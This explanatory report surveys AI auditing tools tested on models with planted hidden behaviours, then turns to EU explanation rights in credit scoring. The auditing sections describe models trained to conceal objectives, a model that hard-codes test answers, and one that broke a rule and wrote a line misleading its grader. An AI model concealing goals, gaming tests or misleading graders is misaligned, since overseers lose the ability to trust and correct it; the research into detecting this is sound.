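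The lead of the winning tool, scaffolded text completion, also depends on which models are tested. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that learned from documents, perhaps because continuing a text resembles their training. The four groups are the same size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the two groups that learned from conversations. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

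The ranking of tools also changes with the behaviour. In 41 of 64 runs, the agent using Petri's records found the habit of deferring to users who are wrong, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, the agent succeeded in 37 runs with Petri's records and 60 with chat alone. SAEs helped little overall, but on one group of targets they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8. On the same targets, detection reached 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. An auditor who doesn't yet know the behaviour cannot pick the tool that suits it, which is a reason to use several.

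### The gap between a tool's evidence and its value to the agent

Full investigations are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool on its own. In one test, Haiku 4.5 reads only a fixed batch of the tool's output and makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told the planted behaviour and judges whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. Several tools that did well in these tests failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

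AuditBench used the second kind of test to set the strength of honesty steering, which also outscored some other steering methods in that test that were then dropped. But giving the agent honesty steering cut the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, the worst result of any tool.

The paper gives three causes for the gap. One is that agents often fail to use a good tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When the agent had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words the target would probably have chosen anyway.

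Noisy output can also distract an agent from a better line of inquiry. Models steered towards honesty often admit to faults they do not have, which the agent then investigates. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the chat-only agent hardly ever raised.

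Finally, an agent can have the right evidence and still not name the behaviour. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE tool listed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another target grows peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents reported it as sycophancy.

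The gap is direct evidence that a tool's score depends on who uses it. Text completion gives the clearest comparison because the technique and the investigator stay the same. The agent scores about 35% when it writes its own prompts and 58% when a helper model writes them. An expert who already knew how to write such prompts might get most of that gain from the plain tool, and would then rank it far higher than AuditBench does.

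The standalone tests are harder to compare with the investigations. Sonnet 4.5 has the answer when it judges the evidence, so it can recognise a clue that an investigator would miss. Haiku 4.5 does not have the answer in either setting, but reading one batch of output is easier than deciding which tool to call, what to ask next and when to give up on a lead. Both differences contribute to the gap in results.

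### Would another auditor rank the tools differently?

Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available in late 2026. A stronger agent might call tools more often and ignore more of their noise, which would help white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues think that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. But a stronger agent might also find the same information without the tools.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model to do whatever it believed its training would reward, including things users would not want, and to conceal this motive. Three of the four human teams that audited it discovered the objective, and SAEs were among the techniques they used. Four teams are too few to rank the tools, and a team that has learned the answer cannot audit the same model again.

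AI agents can repeat the exercise. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a model with the same hidden objective. The agent's tools included the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which the paper introduces. An NLA consists of two language models. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. They are trained to make the rebuilt vector match the original.

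According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing any of the target's training data. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any setup.

SAEs thus seem to have helped the human teams more than this agent, but the tools also differed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their SAE only on generic text and note that earlier successes on this task depended on access to the target's training data. An earlier agent succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents used to plant the objective but failed with one trained without them.

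The experiment also gave the same agent different tasks. NLAs helped it find the motive behind the target's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but did not significantly increase the number of habits it found. When the agent could search only the documents that had planted the objective, and no later training data, plain search worked well and NLAs added nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a clause to an earlier grading scheme because the scheme gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. The change is reasonable, but it means white-box tools' scores depend partly on what the grader accepts as proof.

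Some evidence suggests that a tool helps a stronger reader less. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to infer facts such as an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so descriptions had less room to improve its accuracy.

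Auditors increasingly work in mixed teams of people and agents, which may have different needs from people or agents working alone. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in generative AI with and without help from agents. The help raised their average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2% and influenced what they explored next. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour automated auditors bring out can also depend on the context they start with. None of these studies gives people and agents the same set of tools on the same models, so they don't show whether AuditBench's ranking of tools would hold for a human team.

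### Planted behaviours and natural ones

AuditBench can mark the agent's guesses because its designers chose which behaviour to train into each model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave traces that are unusually easy to read.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this concern on 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They planted each quirk using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Quirks were often harder to find when they were built into a stage of the model's ordinary training than when they were added afterwards, and generally much harder to find when the model had learned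 them by imitating another model's answers. Otherwise, the effect of a training method was inconsistent across tools, quirks and base models. The models have only about a billion parameters, so the size of these effects may differ in larger ones, but the result weakens any claim that a score on planted behaviours measures how useful a tool is in general.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied models without planting any behaviour in them. They looked for odd behaviour in replies to prompts drawn mostly from real conversations, then edited the prompts to see what caused it. One model, Gemma 3, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies. The original names had apparently caused the error.

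Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve its predictions over the transcript alone for either of the main models studied. Allowing more or fewer tool calls made almost no difference. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, so the choice of reader hardly mattered in this test, at least among strong AI models.

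Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the contrast with planted behaviours. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, such as a word nobody has mentioned, so an auditor can find it by looking for what does not belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, which is hard to recognise as the cause. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, NLA descriptions stated the causal link outright in 0.6% of cases.

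The test is limited because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding an unknown behaviour, which is what AuditBench measures. Anyone with access to the model could also simply try the edit. The test excluded tools that intervene in the model, such as steering. Its result therefore does not rule out that the tools it did test could help an auditor decide which of many thousands of transcripts to read.

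### Interpretability in pre-release audits

Laboratories have begun to use these tools on models they are about to release. Much of the published detail concerns Anthropic, whose staff and fellows also took part in most of the experiments above. Its audits combine interpretability with other methods. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. The same agent elicited behaviour that Anthropic described in Claude 4's system card, the developer's published account of a model's testing.

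Auditors began using NLAs in 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began, and even before any plausible clue in the prompt. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The auditors already knew about the behaviour and were looking for its cause. Developers also need to know the cause to fix the behaviour, but AuditBench does not score whether auditors find it.

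NLAs are also used to study what a model may believe without saying so. During training, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros and added a line to its code declaring that it had used none. According to NLA descriptions, the line was a way to mislead a grader, although the model had not written anything to that effect. Anthropic also reports that for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this measure changed as expected when they made test prompts more realistic. They treat it as a relative measure because nobody can observe the belief itself.

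AuditBench cannot show how far to trust such readings, because there is no planted answer to check them against. Karvonen and colleagues observe that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 use interpretability on such questions, with most of the examples hedged. They also doubt that the tools give auditors many ideas they would not have had anyway. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper, without the causes, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models. But if a capable auditor can usually list the likely causes, it needs tools that help it choose between them, and the tools failed at this in the prompt-editing test.

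Readable text makes this choice look easier than it is. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor model had to pick the true description of an activation from a line-up. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true description with one, two or four claims falsified, it chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time. NLA descriptions also invent details of the conversation, including quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several words of the transcript, and try to confirm them by other methods before relying on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), finds it unclear whether current methods for studying a model's mechanisms are enough to deal with the serious failures that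 behavioural tests miss.

Developers and auditors could also disagree about which version of an NLA is best. The score used in training measures how accurately the second model rebuilds the activation. Bazzani and Mossing tracked this score and several audit-style tests through training. All of them improved dramatically at first. The score then kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or how the model had reached an answer in mathematics. A developer who went by the score would keep the final version, while an auditor with either of those questions would do better with an earlier one.

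## A refused phone contract: explanations that let a person contest a decision

An auditor can query a model many times, but a person rejected by the model usually gets one decision, perhaps with one explanation, and must use that to decide whether to accept the decision, reapply later or contest it. European law gives people in this position a right to an explanation, and in 2025 a court set out what that explanation has to achieve, in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month.

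### CK and the credit score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) that she was not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because the information was protected as a trade secret.

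D&B had told CK her score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how D&B had arrived at the score. D&B provided nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, still decided that D&B had met its obligation, so CK took the city to court.

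The information she had received did not seem to match the refusal. The score that D&B disclosed showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court worried that if people cannot check what a company tells them, the company could give them false information.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum that D&B should disclose: the data about CK that it had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said D&B should also provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. A developer could use these disclosures to reproduce the score. The Vienna court asked the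 EU's highest court how much of this CK was entitled to.

### What the law requires of the explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

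D&B only calculated a score, and the phone operator made the decision. But the EU's highest court held in a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach a result. The main purpose of the explanation is to let them use their rights under Article 22, including the right to contest the decision. The court also compared translations of the GDPR, which render "meaningful" as "useful", "relevant" or "important", and treated these meanings as complementary.

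A company cannot satisfy this right just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain even a complex model. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the Court of Justice left the decision to the Vienna court and did not say how many variations D&B would have to describe.

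Faithfulness still matters, because the explanation must concern the procedure "actually applied". If the phone operator had received a different score from the favourable one, D&B could not satisfy the law by clearly explaining the favourable score. It would have to explain how it reached the result behind the refusal.

CK, like other readers, could not tell from the explanation alone whether it was faithful. The problem became apparent only because the favourable score contradicted the refusal.

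The ruling on trade secrets offers one possible way to check an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The authority's task is to weigh interests rather than test the explanation against the model, but it can run that test if it has the formula.

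### A second right, in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly imposes duties on companies that build or use AI, but it also gives people a right to an explanation. Under the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the system is on the Act's list of high-risk systems, which includes credit scoring, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation.

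In a legal opinion for the Austrian government, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) interpret Article 86 as somewhat broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. In their view, it covers any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the decision. If a bank employee studies a credit score and then decides personally, the case might fall outside Article 22 but still within Article 86.

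However, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. The GDPR may change, because a draft law to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, as Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act*.

The date on which Article 86 begins to apply is open to dispute. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several sections on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, but Article 86 is in a different chapter and, on the wording of the law, kept the earlier date. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027, because none are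 classified as high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which names credit scoring.

Even after that date, the Act will generally apply to systems that were already in use only if their design changes significantly. Article 86 may therefore not help someone refused a loan by an older model.

### The nearest input that changes the result

Counterfactual explanations seem well suited to these rights because they concern facts about the person and are short. The usual method looks for the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision:

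*x*\* = arg min *d*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *f* is the model's decision, *x′* is an altered version of the data, and *d* measures how far apart the two versions are. The explanation, *x*\*, is the closest altered version that gets a different decision.

Suppose a bank calculates an applicant's risk like this:

risk = 0.65 + 0.15 × *woman* − 0.20 × *income* + 0.05 × *debts*

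Monthly income and total debts are in thousands of euros, and *woman* is 1 for women and 0 for men. The bank grants a loan if the risk is below 0.5. One applicant is a woman with an income of €2,000 a month and, according to the bank's file, debts of €4,000. Her risk is 0.65 + 0.15 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, so the bank refuses.

She would have got the loan with an income just above €2,500 or with debts just below €2,000. To decide which change is smaller, the bank could divide each by a typical difference between applicants, say €800 for income and €2,000 for debts. The change in income then has a distance of 500 / 800, or 0.625, and the change in debts 2,000 / 2,000, or 1. The change in income is smaller, so the bank tells her that it would have granted the loan if she had earned slightly more than €2,500 a month.

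The advice depends on how distance is measured. If debts typically differed by €5,000, the change in debts would have a distance of 0.4, and the bank would tell her to reduce her debts instead. Both explanations are true, and the bank chooses the measure. Some methods reduce this problem by offering several counterfactuals, but the applicant then has more to read.

A related criticism is that the formula treats inputs as if people could change them one at a time. She might earn €500 more by changing employers, but if the model also counted time in the current job, her estimated risk could then rise. The bank might also replace the model before she applies again. These objections concern recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result next time. A counterfactual can fail an applicant more seriously when she has grounds to contest the decision, meaning to challenge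 it as wrong or unlawful.

### What the applicant would not find out

Suppose the applicant repaid €3,000 of her debts last year and the bank never updated its file. Her debts are really €1,000, so her risk should have been 0.65 + 0.15 − 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the bank should have granted the loan. But only her income appears in the explanation, so she could spend a year trying to earn more to get a loan she already qualified for.

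The formula also adds 0.15 because she is a woman. A man with the same file would have had a risk of 0.45 and received the loan. A bank that wants to give practical advice has good reason to leave sex out of its search for counterfactuals, since she can hardly change it, but leaving it out also hides the strongest evidence of discrimination.

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC says it wants explanations to reveal errors and discrimination. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." BEUC also argues that an explanation under Article 86 should allow people to recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight. This is a campaigner's reading of the law, and companies have a reason to resist it because they would have to supply the evidence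 against themselves.

Feature attribution would serve this applicant better. For a score that simply adds up its inputs, SHAP multiplies each input's weight by the difference between the applicant and the average. If the average applicant earns €2,500 and owes €3,000, and half of all applicants are women, she would see this:

| Input | In the bank's file | Average applicant | Effect on her risk |
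|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €2,000 | €2,500 | +0.10 |
| Debts | €4,000 | €3,000 | +0.05 |
| Sex | Woman | Half are women | +0.075 |

The average risk is 0.375, and the three effects bring hers to 0.60. She can see from the table that the bank has the wrong figure for her debts and that it counted her sex against her, which gives her two grounds for a challenge. The counterfactual is still the better explanation for recourse, but the attribution is better for contestation, even though the reader and the decision are the same. This example uses invented numbers, so it proves only that such a rank reversal can happen, not how often it does.

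The attribution can also leave problems hidden. If a bank printed only the effects, without the values in its file, the wrong debt figure would again be hidden. And if the model used occupation instead of sex, and women were concentrated in the occupations it marked down, the table would list occupation but not sex. Detecting the pattern would require comparing many applicants, which a person with only her own file cannot do.

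As the Court of Justice pointed out, a separate part of Article 15 lets people check their data by giving them access to it. The applicant could use it to get a copy of her file and find the outdated debts. A defender of counterfactuals could therefore argue that the law does not require the explanation to expose wrong data. But an explanation that mentions only income gives the applicant little reason to ask for her file, or to look closely at her debts once she has it.

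The defender's better argument concerns the choice of counterfactual. If the applicant could rerun the model with either her real debts entered or her sex changed, she would see the refusal turn into an approval. Both tests are counterfactuals, though neither involves searching for the nearest change. The court's suggestion that D&B describe the effect of different data would fit a what-if tool like this at least as well as it fits a single recommended change.

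None of these explanations includes the reason for using a factor. A person contesting a decision may accept that the bank counted a factor but deny that it should have. EU guidelines on the GDPR recommend telling people which categories of data a company uses and why it considers them relevant. Counterfactuals and attributions lack that justification because it is not in the model's inputs and outputs.

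### Legal experts judge three kinds of explanation

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations against the GDPR. Nine academics and professionals who work on AI and law completed an online questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six of them to follow up on their answers.

The experts considered an imaginary bank that assesses loan applications with a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, trained on data on borrowers in southern Germany. The model calculated a risk score and granted the loan if the score was below 0.5. The bank then explained the decision to the customer, who had no special knowledge of law or AI.

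State and colleagues generated the explanations with three existing methods:

- SHAP produced feature attributions, either for one customer or on average for all of them.
- DiCE produced several counterfactuals at once. Each was a similar customer's file for which the model would have made the opposite decision.
- LORE produced a pair of rules. One stated the conditions that led to the actual decision, and the other stated conditions that would have led to a different one. For the applicant above, the second rule might be that the bank grants the loan if her debts are below €2,000.

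The researchers asked the experts whether the explanations were understandable, complete and compliant with the GDPR, and what they would improve. The researchers also wanted to know whether legal reasoning changed when the model's prediction was wrong. They analysed the answers with grounded theory, which builds categories from what participants say instead of starting with a fixed list.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their judgements on compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the three methods satisfied the GDPR. These judgements were closely tied to whether an explanation would let customers exercise their rights, which is broadly the standard that the EU's highest court applied to CK's case. The study also raised the problem that a bank and its customer may want different things from an explanation.

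That conflict limits what the study can show about applicants. In the questionnaire, the experts answered as the bank's legal consultant, so they were judging whether the bank had met its obligations. The interviews allowed a wider range of perspectives. The researchers also assumed that the bank gave the explanations voluntarily and did not manipulate them, which CK's experience gives reason to doubt. With nine participants, the study is better at identifying problems than at ranking methods. Still, if specialists in AI and law struggled with these explanations, ordinary customers probably would too.

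State and colleagues describe an older project, by Huynh and colleagues in 2021, that addressed the missing information differently. Researchers and regulators identified 13 categories of explanation for loan decisions. They then used records of how the data had moved through the system to build a written explanation covering eight of the categories. It included how the lender had collected the data, which SHAP, DiCE and LORE all leave out. An applicant with outdated debts in her file could use that information to find where the error came from.

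### How to test whether people can contest a decision

A benchmark for people in CK's position would have to measure whether an explanation helps them contest a flawed decision. Researchers could plant faults, much as AuditBench plants behaviours. They would build a lending model, create a set of refusals and decide in advance what, if anything, is wrong with each one.

Some refusals would rest on wrong data. An error of this kind matters to the result if correcting it changes the decision:

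*f*(*x*<sub>recorded</sub>) ≠ *f*(*x*<sub>true</sub>)

In the example above, the risk is 0.60 with the recorded debts and 0.45 with the true ones, so the error passes this test. Other refusals would depend on an unlawful factor, such as the applicant's sex. A third group of refusals would be sound, and would be included because an explanation is of little use if it persuades everyone to complain.

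Each participant would receive a refusal, an explanation and evidence of the applicant's real circumstances, such as payslips and loan statements. Since the law gives people access to their data as well, participants should also get a copy of the bank's file. One group would get the file with no explanation, so that the researchers could see what the explanation adds. Participants would then answer three questions:

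1. Is anything wrong with this decision?
2. If so, what is your reason for challenging it?
3. What do you want the bank to do?

The first question yields two figures, the share of faulty refusals that participants challenge and the share of sound ones. Suppose people given explanation A challenge 70% of the faulty refusals and 60% of the sound ones, while people given explanation B challenge 50% and 10%. People given A challenge more of the faulty refusals, but they barely distinguish them from sound ones. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives 10 percentage points for A and 40 for B.

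Lawyers could grade the answers to the second question without knowing which explanation the participant had seen. "The bank says I owe €4,000 but I owe €1,000" would count as a valid ground, and "I really need the loan" would not. The third question distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. An applicant who responds to a wrong debt figure by promising to earn more has understood the explanation but missed her best option, which is to contest the figure.

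The researchers would have to check faithfulness separately, by running the model. They should also grade a challenge on its grounds rather than its success, because a bank may reject a good argument for reasons that have more to do with the bank than with the explanation.

Role-play weakens this design. Real applicants know their own lives and care about the outcome, while participants have to learn an invented person's finances from a folder. Participants may overlook an error that the real person would notice, or study the papers more carefully than a busy applicant would. Volunteers could check their own data instead, but then researchers would need permission to plant errors in it and a reliable record of the correct information.

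The work that State and colleagues review leaves it unclear how often researchers test whether explanations help people find an error or state a ground for a challenge. They cite a 2021 survey which found that only 21% of counterfactual methods had been tested with people. They also cite a 2024 survey of user studies in explainable AI, which organises the field around trust, understanding, fairness, usability and how well people and AI perform together. It has no separate category for finding errors or stating grounds for a challenge, although a study of understanding could include either. State and colleagues' own study asked experts whether explanations met a legal standard, and did not measure whether customers could use them to contest a refusal.

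## The EU AI Act: explanations a regulator can check

A customer refused by a bank needs an explanation of one decision, but the bank's regulator has to judge the system behind thousands of decisions, as well as similar systems at competing banks. Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives the customer a right to an explanation, is of limited use for this. The regulator depends more on the Act's duties for companies that build and use high-risk systems, because these determine what evidence it can expect to see.

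### What companies must provide

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, which use it in their work. If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable".

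Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system in use, such as the bank employee who reviews refusals. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to "correctly interpret" the output and override it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

An accurate explanation can still be misread. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a doctor who uses SHAP to understand a model that predicts heart disease. On a chart of one patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP scores for age rise with age, so the doctor would conclude that being older raises the predicted risk. But when the researchers changed only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell as the age rose. Changing the age can also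 change the scores of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which the chart for age doesn't show. The doctor's reading is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate effect for each input, as the loan formula in the previous section does.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the technical documentation that a provider must prepare. It includes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, and signed and dated test reports. Most of this describes the whole system, and a provider could write much of it from its development records without any interpretability method.

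### Postponed until 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus also postponed them, to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. The Act's bans, its rules for general-purpose models and some transparency rules already apply, but those transparency rules cover matters such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Apart from Article 86, whose starting date is open to dispute, nothing in force under the Act requires anyone to explain how a credit-scoring system reaches its results.

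According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems launched before the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank's scoring system launched in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned could therefore stay exempt indefinitely.

Orrick names trouble with technical standards as one cause of the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal) can presume that it complies with the law. If anyone sets a pass mark for explanations, it will probably be in a standard.

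### Metrics for accuracy, but not for explanations

Articles 13 and 14 set no interpretability metric or minimum score, but Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to declare a system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page, which gives part of the Act's preamble, says the Commission should encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with organisations that specialise in measurement.

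Annex IV requires providers to document the metrics they used to measure compliance with the other requirements in the same part of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14. A provider that measures interpretability would therefore have to report how, but it could choose the measure.

The draft standards do not appear to fill this gap. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, is the English version of a European draft on human oversight that was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Its table of contents lists a section on testing for automation bias and others on tools and training for interpreting outputs. No heading mentions a score or threshold for explanations, though a section with a broader heading could include one. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes a companion draft on transparency as terminology, requirements and guidance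 for any sector. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still called that document a draft in November.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a check in which the assessor verifies that a system provides understandable explanations using a recognised technique, such as feature attribution. As worded, the check establishes only that an explanation exists and comes from a recognised technique, so a bank could pass with an explanation that hides what the regulator most wants to know.

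### How a regulator differs from an auditor

A safety auditor usually studies one model at a time, often with the developer's help, and can follow up a hunch. In AuditBench, one right guess in ten is enough to succeed. But a regulator that accused a bank of ten breaches and could prove only one would struggle to defend its accusations in court. Companies do appeal, as Dun & Bradstreet Austria did in CK's case.

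For evidence to hold up on appeal, the other side's expert must be able to repeat the test and get the same result. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that transparency duties are meaningful if they produce documents that people can read and check. It suggests that standards could require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics and a measure of the variation between runs. Several of the SAE metrics described earlier would do badly under such a rule because their scores varied greatly with the random seed.

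A regulator also has to compare firms. One bank may use a decision tree, another a neural network, and a third a system from a vendor that won't explain how it works. The regulator can't compare a list of attention heads from the second bank with anything from the other two, but all three systems can process the same test applications.

Regulators' access to AI systems varies. According to Orrick, the Omnibus clarified the power of the EU's AI Office to request information and carry out remote and on-site inspections. The office alone oversees systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model and those integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. But a regulator with legal powers may still lack the staff to use them, and it will then rely on explanations written by the company it is investigating.

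### The case against explanations from an interested party

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that regulators should not rely on post-hoc explanations at all. A separate method, such as SHAP or a search for counterfactuals, produces these explanations after the model has made its decision. Colleagues debugging a model together all want the most revealing explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan gains from one that leaves the customer little to challenge.

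The bank can choose between different explanations without lying, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Each explanation method measures something different, and someone has to choose the method, its settings and the model. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a well-known German credit dataset. They then trained two kinds of model on the same data. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other.

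SHAP also depends on the group with which it compares a person. In the previous section, SHAP added 0.075 to the applicant's risk for being a woman, because the comparison was with all applicants, half of them women. Suppose the bank compares her only with other women, who on average earn €2,200 a month and owe €3,000:

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with women only |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.375 | 0.51 |
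| Effect of income | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Effect of debts | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Effect of sex | +0.075 | 0 |
| Her risk | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both columns are correct. A developer studying why the model refuses some women and accepts others might well prefer the second column, but it would hide the discrimination from a regulator. Bordt and colleagues demonstrate the same effect on an invented dataset with two groups. Researchers have also repeatedly shown that explanations can be deliberately manipulated.

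Bordt and colleagues think a regulator would be wasting effort by checking the explanations. To find out whether an explanation matches the model, an examiner has to run the model on cases she chooses. If she can do that, she can test the model for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations. With the source code and training data, she could also rule out bad implementations, but she still couldn't prove that the bank should have chosen a different, equally reasonable explanation.

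### Where the argument holds

The argument is convincing for discrimination. A regulator who suspects that a lending model treats women worse should compare refusal rates for women and men, or change the sex recorded in a sample of files and rerun the model, before reading the bank's explanation of the model.

The argument is weaker where the law requires the explanation itself, as the GDPR does under the ruling in CK's case. If a customer complains that she did not get a proper explanation, the authority has to assess the one she received, which it cannot do by testing only the model. Bordt and colleagues wrote three years before that ruling, when it was unsettled whether the GDPR required explanations.

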